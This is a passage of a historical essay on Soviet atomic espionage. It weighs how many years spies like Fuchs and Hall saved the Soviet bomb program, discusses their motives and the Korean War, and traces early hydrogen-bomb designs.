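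General Groves believed that uranium was scarce and tried to keep it from the Soviet Union by bringing the world's supply under Western control. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become Soviet territory, and Groves had American aircraft bomb a plant near Berlin that had produced uranium metal for the German project. According to Reed and Kramish, the belief that a Soviet bomb was decades away rested on the Soviet shortage of uranium.

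In 1943, a Soviet purchasing agent asked to buy several hundred pounds of uranium compounds under the wartime aid program. American officials at first refused, but Groves approved the sale. He feared that a refusal would reveal American interest in uranium, and he hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The amount was too small to matter much.

German uranium mattered far more. In May 1945 Soviet physicists in the uniforms of secret police colonels arrived in Berlin to look for scientists, equipment and ore. Khariton and a colleague, Isaak Kikoin, learned from a factory's records that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium somewhere. They had the head of its Belgian office arrested, and after a night with military counterintelligence he named a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. After finding nothing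 in nine of those ten, the physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a tannery in the last.

Another Soviet team had found nearly 100 tons at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds in all. Reed and Kramish give only 45 tons, but that is close to the first reactor's load and may refer only to the part used there. Either way, the captured uranium was enough to start the Soviet reactors. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed it had saved the project a year.

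Uranium captured in Germany saved the Soviet program a year, as much time as some authors credit to all the spying. That saving did not depend on the American program. Soviet teams collected the uranium before the bombing of Hiroshima, and although intelligence about the American project had helped to make them want it, they could have seized it without knowing about an American bomb.

Captured uranium could not supply a growing industry, so the Soviet government searched for ore. In 1946 its geologists found large deposits in the Ore Mountains of eastern Germany, and mines in Eastern Europe supplied most of the early uranium. In the Soviet Union, more than 250 teams searched for deposits, and every geological survey, whatever its purpose, had to look for radioactivity. Reed and Kramish report that the teams found 50 deposits with reserves of 84,000 tons. The Soviet stock of uranium grew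 from about five tons in 1945 to 6,800 tons in 1955. Groves had treated uranium as rare because few people had had a reason to search for it.

### German scientists and materials

The Soviet searchers also took people from Germany, some of whom went willingly while others had little choice. Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of Germany's main uranium producer, agreed to go to Berlin for a few days of discussion, but the Soviets took him to the USSR and he did not return home for ten years. He helped set up the factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, that made uranium metal for the reactors. After the 1949 test the Soviet government made him a Hero of Socialist Labor, the only German to receive that honour.

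Beria told Manfred von Ardenne, who had run a private laboratory in Berlin, to build the atomic bomb. Von Ardenne thought that anyone who did so would never see Germany again, so he proposed that his institute work on uranium enrichment and leave the bomb to the Russians. Beria's committee agreed after half an hour's discussion. Oleynikov finds that the Germans contributed most to enrichment, especially to the gaseous diffusion plants. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so this work did little to bring forward the 1949 test, and less than Riehl's uranium metal did.

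The documents captured in Germany were less useful. Soviet troops found the archives of Berlin's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics intact, with a full account of the German uranium project, but Soviet theorists could already solve harder reactor problems than the ones in Werner Heisenberg's calculations.

German industry also supplied the pure calcium that the Soviet Union lacked. Riehl's factory used calcium to turn uranium compounds into metal, and it had to be extremely pure because a trace of boron absorbs enough neutrons to spoil a reactor. A chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany made it. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt describes how he and other American intelligence officers learned of this in December 1946 from an engineer who had worked there. The Soviet Union ordered 30 tons a month, while American firms made three to five tons a year for all purposes other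 than atomic energy.

The Americans tried to cut off supplies of equipment. In April 1946 they restricted exports of vacuum pumps, which blocked a Soviet order in New York, and in 1947 they stopped deliveries of pumps and special steel to eastern Germany. Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can say how much this slowed the Soviet project, but he is sure that it forced Soviet industry to make more things for itself.

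In 1948 British and American officers planned to have an agent at Bitterfeld add a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well to the calcium, so that uranium made with it would stop a reactor. The Americans supplied the boron without any paperwork. Then the works stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent, afraid of being caught, refused to add enough boron. No sabotage had taken place by the time of the Soviet test.

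### Reactors and plutonium

Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It was a stack of uranium and graphite, much like the one Enrico Fermi had built in Chicago in 1942. The graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. It has to be extremely pure because impurities absorb neutrons, and Soviet industry found it hard to produce enough. The first plutonium-production reactor, at Mayak in the Urals, needed 365 tons of graphite. To build it, 45,000 workers and thousands of prisoners dug a pit 40 metres deep.

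Intelligence helped with the design of the Mayak reactor. A running reactor produces a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. Soviet sources had warned Kurchatov about this, and the Mayak reactor had enough spare reactivity to keep running.

The reactor started on 10 June 1948 and soon ran into trouble. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) dates satisfactory operation to that autumn. Holloway recalls worse problems and says the operators had to close it for a year. A closure that long hardly fits the other dates, because the Mayak complex had delivered enough plutonium for a bomb by the end of June 1949. But the plutonium certainly came late. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet its deadlines.

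Chemists then had to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. Scientists at the Radium Institute had devised a process that they expected to purify it by a factor of a million. The actual factor was 860, and the chemists had to develop the whole process again. The extraction plant received its first fuel on 22 December 1948 and obtained a tenth of a gram of plutonium from it. By the end of March the complex had made 8.7 grams of plutonium metal. Plutonium catches fire easily, and according to Liya Sokhina, a chemist who worked there, only 40 per cent of the metal was left after shaping. Much of the rest ended up as dust on the ceiling, and she collected it from the rafters with a broom and a bag, without a mask or gloves.

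Soviet managers saved time by accepting injuries that American managers would not have. In 1949, more than 30 per cent of the workers in the extraction plant received between 100 and 400 rads of radiation. The American limit was five rads a year when Reed and Kramish wrote in 1996.

Vladimir Barkovsky, who handled scientific intelligence in London during the war, told the 1996 reunion that his service had contacts inside the American plutonium and uranium plants. But he said it was virtually impossible to steal the details of fuel processing, metallurgy and weapon manufacture. Much of this knowledge was tacit, and Soviet workers had to learn it by making their own mistakes.

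Reed and Kramish compare how long the two countries took to get from a first chain reaction to a first explosion. The Americans took 31 months, from December 1942 to July 1945, and the Soviets took 32, from December 1946 to August 1949. Soviet scientists had the design of a working bomb throughout, while the Americans had to invent theirs, but the Soviet Union was also rebuilding a devastated country and had to create several industries from nothing. The stolen material may have made up for these handicaps, but the Soviets still did not complete this stage faster than the Americans had.

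### The Smyth Report

Much of what the Americans had done was public by the end of 1945. Groves had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an edited history of the Manhattan Project, partly so that its scientists would know what they were free to discuss. The US government released the history a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and by the end of the year Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies in translation.

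Kurchatov already knew most of what was in the Smyth Report, and he knew about implosion, which the report left out. But he could show his secret papers to hardly anyone, while the published report could reach thousands of people. Every engineer and chemist on the project could own a copy, and they used it as a textbook. Sokhina, whose job gave her no reason to see intelligence papers, named it as one of the things that had helped.

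The Smyth Report also makes the value of espionage harder to measure. Even without spies, Soviet scientists would have learned from the report that the Americans had made plutonium in large reactors and that the effort had succeeded. But the intelligence that turned Kurchatov towards plutonium had reached him by March 1943, more than two years before the report appeared.

### How much time the spies saved

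Most estimates fall between six months and three years. The authors who give them rarely explain how they reached them.

The Nuclear Museum's history of the Soviet program puts the time saved at six months to two years, citing unspecified scholarship. Kovalchuk and colleagues say about a year, also without a calculation. They work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, so they have some reason to give his physicists most of the credit. Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean a saving of 16 to 40 months. In his 2018 interview, Holloway gave no date and said only that the work would have gone more slowly.

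Khariton and Smirnov reject the idea that spies made the bomb but do not estimate how much time espionage saved. Khariton, who knew where the design had come from, accepted elsewhere that intelligence saved time and helped to avoid a failed first test. Most other Soviet scientists are poor witnesses. Speakers at the 1996 reunion repeatedly said they had not benefited from foreign intelligence, and Reed and Kramish ask how they would have known. Barkovsky might have had a motive to exaggerate the role of espionage, but he told the meeting that it "debunks the theory that espionage had the most important role". Reed and Kramish are unsure how far to trust his modesty, since he was a professional and told them nothing they did not already know.

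The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, although he grants that it reduced uncertainty. He has a good case. Soviet scientists repeated much of the stolen work, and they had the design about three and a half years before they had the plutonium. Without the design, they could have spent those years developing implosion while others built the reactors. The Soviet program could not test a bomb until 1949 because plutonium production was the slowest part.

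But this argument applies mainly to the bomb's design. Intelligence received in 1943 had pointed Kurchatov towards plutonium before he had a reactor, and later warnings kept him from pursuing a plutonium gun and from running into trouble with xenon. This information either saved time in the slowest part of the work or prevented mistakes that might have delayed the project by a year or more. Reducing uncertainty also saves time when a project has to commit thousands of workers to a plant before anyone has proved that it will work.

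The uranium route offers a rough check on the larger estimates. Holloway says that the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and that the first bomb would have been a gun-type one if they had produced it earlier. This design is so simple that Soviet physicists would hardly have needed a spy to think of it. So even if they had failed with implosion, they could probably have tested a uranium bomb in 1951 or soon afterwards, which agrees well with the date attributed to Holloway's book. The check is imperfect because Fuchs also supplied information about uranium separation, and without him the enriched uranium might have come later too.

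On this evidence, the spies probably saved the Soviet program one to three years, and the lower half of that range seems more likely than the upper. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came 49 months after the first American test in July 1945. Without the spies, the American lead would have been longer by the amount of time they saved.

| Time saved by spying | Soviet test without spying | American lead |
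|---|---|---|
| None | August 1949 | 49 months |
| 1 year | August 1950 | 61 months |
| 2 years | August 1951 | 73 months |
| 3 years | August 1952 | 85 months |

On these figures espionage cost the United States between a fifth and about two-fifths of the lead it would otherwise have had.

### What the estimates leave out

These estimates all exclude the intelligence from Fuchs and Hall but keep the effects of Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the American monopoly, so none of them shows when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the American program.

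Hiroshima probably affected the date of the first Soviet bomb more than any stolen document did. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand the project by adding 400 people, including support staff, to Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin's spies had by then told him a great deal about the American bomb, but he still felt no urgency. Two weeks after Hiroshima he signed a decree giving the project the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

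The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people, and without the American bomb, Stalin would have had little reason to put so many people to work on a weapon that nobody had shown to be possible. Kurchatov might have gone on with laboratory research for years. Some Soviet physicists were more optimistic about what they could have done alone. Konstantin Petrzhak, who discovered spontaneous fission with Flyorov in 1940, thought that without the German invasion they might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. That is hard to believe, because their first reactor needed 46 tons of uranium and Kurchatov had 20 kilograms in 1943.

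Espionage also influenced the decision to start the Soviet project. Zhang argues that the project would have begun much later without Kaftanov and Molotov, who knew of the foreign work through intelligence. If so, espionage contributed by helping to bring about the order of September 1942, apart from any design information it provided. But Soviet leaders made poor use of this early start. They had not acted on the first reports for a year, and after the order they kept the project small for almost three years.

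### The American forecast

In mid-1949 American intelligence expected the first Soviet test in mid-1950 at the earliest, and more probably in mid-1953. A test in mid-1953 would have meant a lead of about 95 months, ten more than the highest figure in the table. The forecast does not establish when the Soviet Union would have succeeded without spies, so it is not good evidence that espionage saved almost four years.

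The analysts' mistakes also had other causes. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarizes the historian Vince Houghton's view that American intelligence failed against the Soviet Union because it no longer had the central direction that Groves had given it against Germany. Lowenhaupt, who helped make the estimates, blames specific errors. In June 1947 he and his colleagues credited the Soviet Union with 514 tons of uranium oxide and reserves of 2,200 tons of uranium, far too little. By mid-1949 the known stock of purified calcium was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the analysts put the probable supply of uranium at 850 tons because they trusted the ore figure more. Lowenhaupt also admits that it had never occurred to them that the Russians might be planning with full engineering information in hand, the only one of these errors that had to do with espionage.

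The analysts also thought the first Soviet reactor had started in the middle or later part of 1947, but it had been running since December 1946. Lowenhaupt says their earliest date for a test depended on this guess. Correcting it by six to twelve months would have moved that date from mid-1950 to between mid-1949 and the end of that year. The analysts had worked out their earliest date in 1947 by assuming that, in the worst case, Soviet engineers would progress as fast as American ones had. From the first reactor onwards, Soviet engineers very nearly matched the American pace.

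## What an earlier Soviet bomb changed, and the spies' defence

Without the spies, the American monopoly would probably have lasted one to three years longer. Most of the good or harm they did by giving away the bomb must lie in those years, which include the start of the Korean War, ten months after the Soviet test.

Some of the spies said they had made the world safer by stopping one country from having the bomb alone. Whether they were right does not depend on whether they were sincere or had other motives.

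### The reasons the spies gave

In a 1997 statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999), Theodore Hall wrote that in 1944 he had worried about the dangers of an American monopoly on the bomb if a depression followed the war. The Independent's *Obituary* adds that he feared a depression might bring a fascist government to power in the United States, and that this government might use the bomb to dominate the world. Hall conceded that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, but he still thought that "brash youth had the right end of the stick".

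Wellerstein suspects that Hall came up with this justification afterwards, since it was easier to talk about the balance of power in 1997 than in 1944. The KGB's files contain some evidence against this, in a report that Vassiliev copied, written by the journalist whom Hall visited in October 1944. According to the report, when the journalist asked Hall why he would reveal American secrets, he said the Soviet Union should follow the project's progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

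But Hall also called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He wanted the Soviets to know about the bomb because there was no way to take it away from other countries. That is quite different from a general objection to monopolies. He later claimed that he had intended only a brief meeting to tell the Soviets that the project existed, but according to the same report, he offered to arrange further meetings about the experiments.

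Alan Nunn May and David Greenglass came closer to justifying their spying purely as a way to balance power. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group with roots in the atomic scientists' movement, quotes both. May said he had found the whole affair extremely painful and had acted for "the safety of mankind", so that atomic energy would not be confined to the United States. Greenglass testified that if both great powers had the bomb, "they would offset each other". He also believed that Stalin and his colleagues were geniuses who used force only with pain in their hearts. The federation's most eloquent example is a long statement attributed to a spy called Perseus, whom the KGB probably invented.

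Klaus Fuchs, who gave away the most, hardly used the balance defence. He confessed that he had trusted Soviet policy completely and had believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. According to The National Archives, he at first intended to tell the Soviets only that work on a bomb was under way, but went further when they asked for details. He said he had kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called "a controlled schizophrenia". After the war he came to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did, but still believed that it would build a new world.

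Fuchs's lawyer argued at trial that the first three offences could not have harmed the state because Russia was then an ally, according to a BBC report cited in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*. That defence doesn't apply to what Fuchs passed on from Harwell after the war, by which time the alliance had collapsed.

### Would the United States have attacked?

In its strongest form, the balance defence holds that the world is safer with two nuclear powers than with one, whichever country that one is, so it does not require anyone to trust Stalin. A country that alone has the bomb can use it without fear of nuclear retaliation, and has a reason to attack before it loses that advantage. Once a rival has even a few bombs, an attacker may lose some of its own cities.

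Some powerful Americans did think the way Hall feared. General Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. Military planners drew up plans to bomb Soviet cities, including one in May 1948 that called for 50 atomic bombs on 20 cities and one that December that called for 133 bombs on 70 cities. The journalist Dave Lindorff has proposed Hall and Fuchs for the Nobel Peace Prize, and CovertAction Magazine reports that he bases his case partly on declassified planning from this period.

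These plans are weaker evidence than they look, because they set out how the United States would fight a war that they assumed a Soviet attack had started. When Truman heard about the plan of May 1948, he asked for an alternative that used no atomic weapons. The following month, Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to West Berlin. Although the United States was then the only nuclear power and had about 50 bombs, Truman responded by supplying the city by air for almost a year. The Federation of American Scientists has some sympathy for the spies' reasoning but concludes that the West was not inclined to use its temporary advantage to expand, much less to start a preventive war.

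The loudest calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned him. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Anderson wanted to attack because the Soviets now had bombs to destroy. Ending the American monopoly therefore removed one temptation to start a war but created another, since the Soviet arsenal was still small enough for some officers to think they could eliminate it.

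American restraint up to 1949 doesn't settle how the United States would have behaved with a longer monopoly. It had about 300 bombs by the middle of 1950 and several hundred more two years later, so a monopoly that lasted until 1951 or 1952 would have been much more usable than the one Truman had during the Berlin blockade. *The Unknown Jew Who Risked the Electric Chair To Save the Globe*, an admiring article, reports Hall's view that the bomb might have been dropped on China in 1949 or the early 1950s if history had taken its course. The article takes the remark from The Guardian and attributes it to *Bombshell*, the 1997 book about Hall. The year 1949 is implausible, because the United States let the Communists win the Chinese civil war without sending troops or bombers. The early 1950s are more plausible, because by then American and Chinese soldiers were killing each other in Korea.

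### Korea

The main charge against the spies is that they helped cause the Korean War. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) write that Stalin rarely took risks. They doubt he would have armed North Korea and approved its invasion of the South in June 1950 if the Soviet Union had not tested an atomic bomb the year before, since he might have feared that Truman would respond with atomic weapons. They add that the Soviet bomb then deterred Truman from using such weapons in the late summer of 1950, when American troops were nearly driven into the sea, and in the winter, when Chinese forces entered the war.

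The dates fit this argument even if the spies brought the test forward by only a year, which is a low estimate. Without them, the Soviet Union would still have had no bomb when the invasion began. Haynes and Klehr also suggest that with less successful espionage the bomb might not have come until after Stalin died in March 1953. That would require a delay of three and a half years, and the spies probably saved less than that.

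Soviet papers that Russia released in the 1990s give the Korean argument some support. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to back an invasion, and Stalin refused. Kim returned to Moscow in April 1950, and this time Stalin agreed, provided that Mao Zedong did too. A Soviet summary of their talks lists Stalin's reasons. The Chinese Communists had won their war and could spare troops for Korea, and the Soviet Union and China had signed an alliance. Stalin also believed that the Americans were now reluctant to intervene, and that the Soviet bomb had made them more so.

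So the bomb was among Stalin's stated reasons, but not enough by itself. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the Soviet test and a day after Truman announced it, the Soviet leadership turned down another North Korean request to attack. Stalin did not signal that he was willing to help until 30 January 1950. In the meantime, Mao had proclaimed the People's Republic, and Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, had described a Pacific defence line that left out South Korea.

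Historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced Stalin's decision in 1950. Haynes and Klehr treat it as close to decisive. Kathryn Weathersby, who has published many of the Soviet papers, puts more weight on Stalin's reading of American policy in Asia. Michael Gordin holds that Stalin didn't think atomic bombs mattered very much strategically, though he understood how much they mattered to the Americans. Stalin's refusal in September 1949 supports the historians who emphasise other causes, but the papers don't rule out that he would have refused again in 1950 without a bomb.

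The claim that the Soviet bomb restrained Truman is also uncertain. The Soviet weapons plant finished its first three bombs only in 1951, and no Soviet bomber could reach most American cities and return. Truman also had other reasons to hold back: he wanted to keep the American bombs for a war in Europe, Korea had few suitable targets, and his allies were horrified when he told reporters in November 1950 that using the bomb was under consideration. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days. In April 1951 Truman sent nine atomic bombs to the Pacific in case the war spread, which he is unlikely to have done if he thought the Soviet arsenal ruled out their use.

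Haynes and Klehr's two claims about Korea support opposite judgments of the spies. If the Soviet bomb made the invasion possible, the spies share responsibility for the war. If it also stopped Truman from using atomic weapons, it had the effect Hall had hoped for. And if Stalin would have backed Kim anyway, because of China and Acheson's speech, the same war would have begun without the spies, while only the United States had the bomb. This is the strongest argument for Hall's claim that he may have helped to prevent an atomic attack on China.

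There is direct evidence that Stalin counted the bomb among his reasons, but the case that it held Truman back rests mostly on inference. The Korean charge against the spies is therefore somewhat better supported than their defence, though neither is proven.

### Bohr and the Franck Report

Other scientists at Los Alamos shared Hall's fear of an American monopoly. An article from The Nation on the history site Bunk names Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat. None of them spied. Rotblat left the project, and Bohr and Szilard tried to persuade their governments.

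Bohr, the Danish physicist who had done much to explain fission, met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet government about the project before the bomb was ready, without giving technical details, and to propose talks on joint control of atomic energy. He thought that if the Soviets learned of the project only when the bomb went off, they would never believe that the West meant to share control. Churchill was hostile, and that September he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the secret and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked it to the Russians.

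In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned in a report that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, in front of observers from many countries, so that nations might still trust one another enough to agree on controls. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi replied that it could see no acceptable alternative to military use.

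Bohr wanted the West to tell Moscow only that the bomb project existed, and to ask for something in return. The spies had already revealed both the project and the bomb designs without asking for anything in return. Their reports also reflected badly on Stalin's allies, because they showed him that the allies were hiding the largest weapons project of the war. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Stalin showed almost no surprise.

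Secret disclosure was also a poor way to create a balance. A weapon can deter only those who know about it, and the Americans didn't know what the spies had delivered, so for five years Hall's information could not restrain the United States.

Stalin already knew about the project, so following Bohr's advice would have given nothing away, though Bohr could not have known that. It is doubtful that it would have led to an agreement, because any serious system of control needed inspectors, and Stalin's police state kept foreigners out of even ordinary factories. Still, Bohr's plan offered a small chance of avoiding the arms race, while Hall and Fuchs could at most narrow the American lead.

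### Did the spy scandals ruin international control?

Governments did try to agree on controls after the war, and the spy cases came out during that effort. Within weeks of Gouzenko's defection in September 1945, Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, told Truman and Attlee about the documents that exposed Nunn May, the first spy discovered. Although they knew that the Soviets had had a spy in the project, the three leaders proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy on 15 November.

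The public learned of the case in February 1946, while a committee under Acheson was drafting the American proposal. In its report, published that March, the committee proposed putting uranium mines and the most dangerous plants under an international authority. Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. By the end of the year the talks were deadlocked.

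The scandal probably did some damage. It made Congress less willing to share atomic information with anyone, as the McMahon Act of that summer showed, and it can't have made Baruch more flexible. But Haynes and Klehr find that the White House met FBI reports of Soviet spying with indifference and scepticism from late 1945 until early 1947. The worst discoveries came too late to affect Baruch's proposal. Meredith Gardner made his first important break into the atomic cables in December 1946, when he read a message listing the leading scientists at Los Alamos. Fuchs's arrest, which *What's the Context?* describes as sending shock waves through atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States, came in 1950, after serious negotiation with Moscow had ended.

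The main obstacle to Baruch's plan for international control was the order of its steps. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up its own program. Stalin had committed to an all-out program months before Baruch spoke. The American design may have made him even less interested in a bargain, because he could expect to end the American monopoly himself. If so, the spying hurt the chances of international control more than its exposure did.

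Nunn May had stopped meeting his Soviet contacts partly because he thought international control was now possible and secret methods were no longer appropriate. His arrest a few months later helped turn American opinion against international control.

### Two ways of judging the leak

If the balance defence is right that the world became safer when the American monopoly ended, then the monopoly was a danger, and a country can't justify racing by the prospect of one. It could still argue that it needs the bomb by the time a rival has it, as the Americans did at first because they feared Germany. But that argument supports only keeping level with a rival, not seeking the longest possible lead.

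If Haynes and Klehr are right instead, the leak helped bring about a war that killed or maimed hundreds of thousands of people. Stalin and the spies would bear the blame for what they chose to do, but Fuchs could not have stolen the design if Los Alamos had not produced it. A government deciding whether to build a weapon therefore has to count the harm a rival may do with stolen work among the harms of its own program.

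## The hydrogen bomb: old secrets, test fallout and Truman's decision

Early in 1950, while the American government was deciding how hard to work on a hydrogen bomb, it learned that a Soviet spy had known its early plans. The spy, Klaus Fuchs, confessed in London on 27 January. Four days later President Truman ordered work on the new bomb to continue, and in March, after newspapers had reported Fuchs's arrest, he ordered an all-out effort. Fuchs had given away plans for a hydrogen bomb that could not work, but many Americans concluded that Moscow had stolen the hydrogen bomb too.

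### Three designs

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. The fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, sometimes with tritium added. Tritium is a still heavier form that fuses more easily, but it is rare and expensive. Fusion needs such high temperatures that every early design used a fission bomb to start it.

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, worked from 1942 on a design called the Super. A fission bomb would heat one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, and fusion would then spread along the cylinder like a flame. Teller liked it because a designer could make the explosion bigger without limit just by adding deuterium.

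In a layered design, shells of fusion fuel and uranium surround a fission bomb, and ordinary explosives squeeze the whole assembly. Teller thought of this design in 1946, and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov did so independently in 1948. Soviet scientists called their version Sloika, after a layered pastry, and English writers call it the Layer Cake. Ordinary explosives can squeeze the fuel only so hard, which limits the size of the explosion.

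The two-stage design overcame that limit. A fission bomb goes off at one end of a heavy case, and its radiation compresses a separate unit of fusion fuel at the other end. In January 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using one nuclear explosion to compress a second unit, and Teller then suggested using radiation to do the compressing. All modern hydrogen bombs are based on this design, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017).

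### What Fuchs knew and what he passed on

In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos that reviewed the wartime work on the Super, so he knew that design well. He could not have known the design that replaced it, because he left the laboratory on 15 June, more than four years before Ulam and Teller had their idea.

German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the first Soviet two-stage bomb, later used Russian archives to trace what Moscow had received. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* reports that Soviet intelligence had a description of the Super by September 1945. On 28 September 1947 Fuchs met his Soviet contact, Aleksandr Feklisov, in London and told him, wrongly, that Teller and Enrico Fermi had in effect proved that the Super would work. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs handed Feklisov a detailed description, with graphs and measurements. The description assumed that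 fusion would spread through the deuterium, which was what needed to be proved.

American scientists did not test that assumption properly until 1950. Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett found that the Super needed far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced heat.

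Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, set out these failures in a secret memorandum in May 1952. Hirsch and Mathews (*The H-Bomb*, 1990) obtained a censored copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Bethe wrote that the 1950 work had shown "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He added that if the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, Americans could only be glad, because the Soviets would have wasted a lot of effort.

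The Soviets wasted some effort on their version of the Super, which they called the Tube. A group under Yakov Zeldovich studied it from 1946 until the winter of 1953–54, three years after the Americans had found that it would fail.

But the delivery of March 1948 also had an effect that Bethe did not foresee. Although the stolen plans were wrong, they led Soviet leaders to recruit Sakharov, who found a better design. Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a translation that April and took it as evidence that the Americans were making great progress. On 10 June the government ordered a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and gave the Physics Institute of the Academy of Sciences 48 hours to form a second group of theorists under the physicist Igor Tamm. The group included Sakharov, whose living conditions were so poor that the order provided him with a room of his own. Its task was to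 check Zeldovich's calculations on the Tube, and while doing so that autumn, Sakharov thought of the Layer Cake.

Sakharov and his colleagues worked without seeing the intelligence. In March 1949 Khariton asked permission to show Tamm some stolen measurements of how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. Two officials objected that this would let "extra" people see the documents, so on 27 April Tamm received the numbers without being told where they came from. An American journal had published similar measurements twelve days earlier.

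### The proposal by Fuchs and von Neumann

One part of the March 1948 papers was much better than the rest. It described a new way to start the Super, which Fuchs, already a Soviet spy, had invented with John von Neumann. They had filed a patent application for it at Los Alamos on 28 May 1946. Radiation from a fission bomb would heat and compress a small amount of fusion fuel, which would then ignite the main supply. Fuchs and von Neumann meant this only as a starter, but compression by radiation later became the central principle of the two-stage bomb.

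Fuchs told the FBI in 1950 that he had not passed this idea on, but he had. *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) reports that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former intelligence officer, showed sketches from the patent at a 1996 meeting of veterans. Goncharov also finds the scheme in the papers Feklisov received.

Soviet designers made almost no use of it. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, in 1950 they preferred a shock-driven starter because it looked simpler, and kept Fuchs's version as a backup that nobody analysed. On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb for Khariton. They expected hot gas from the first explosion to compress the second unit, and mentioned radiation only as something they could disregard. Zeldovich had been allowed to read the 1948 intelligence since the summer it arrived, so he had probably seen the principle more than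 five years earlier without realising its use.

The Americans seem to have gotten more out of the proposal than the Soviets, for whom Fuchs was spying. According to *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997), they based the starter for a May 1951 test, code-named George, on the patent. Teller was preparing for that test when Ulam came to him, and he adapted the test's use of radiation to Ulam's scheme. Bethe also traced Teller's step to George, though he called it largely accidental that Los Alamos had chosen George's mechanism over two others.

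Bethe and Teller disagreed about this in 1952. Teller argued that the two-stage design was only a short step from the ideas of 1946 and that Fuchs had worked on the crucial idea, so the Soviets might already be ahead. Bethe thought the new design was almost the opposite of the old one and that Fuchs's information was useless or misleading. Wellerstein and Geist point out that the argument was also highly political, because if Teller was right, Robert Oppenheimer and others who had not supported his early work had lost an American lead. The Soviet papers show that Fuchs could have told Moscow about the crucial idea, as Teller claimed, but that the information did little to help the Soviets, as Bethe had argued.

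De Geer also reports a claim that information flowed from the Soviet program to the American one. Shortly before January 1951, Arnold Kramish, who had worked on Soviet nuclear capabilities for the American government, gave Ulam intelligence about Soviet attempts to compress fusion fuel with magnetic fields. Kramish strongly believed that this gave Ulam his idea. That is possible, but Ulam was already studying how one fission bomb might compress another, which is a much closer model for his idea than magnetic compression.

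### Could fallout have given the design away?

The United States tested the two-stage principle on 1 November 1952 in a shot called Mike, and the Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb in November 1955. Hirsch and Mathews asked how the Soviets had caught up so quickly if Fuchs had misled them. They suggested that the Americans had revealed the secret themselves through the radioactive dust from Mike.

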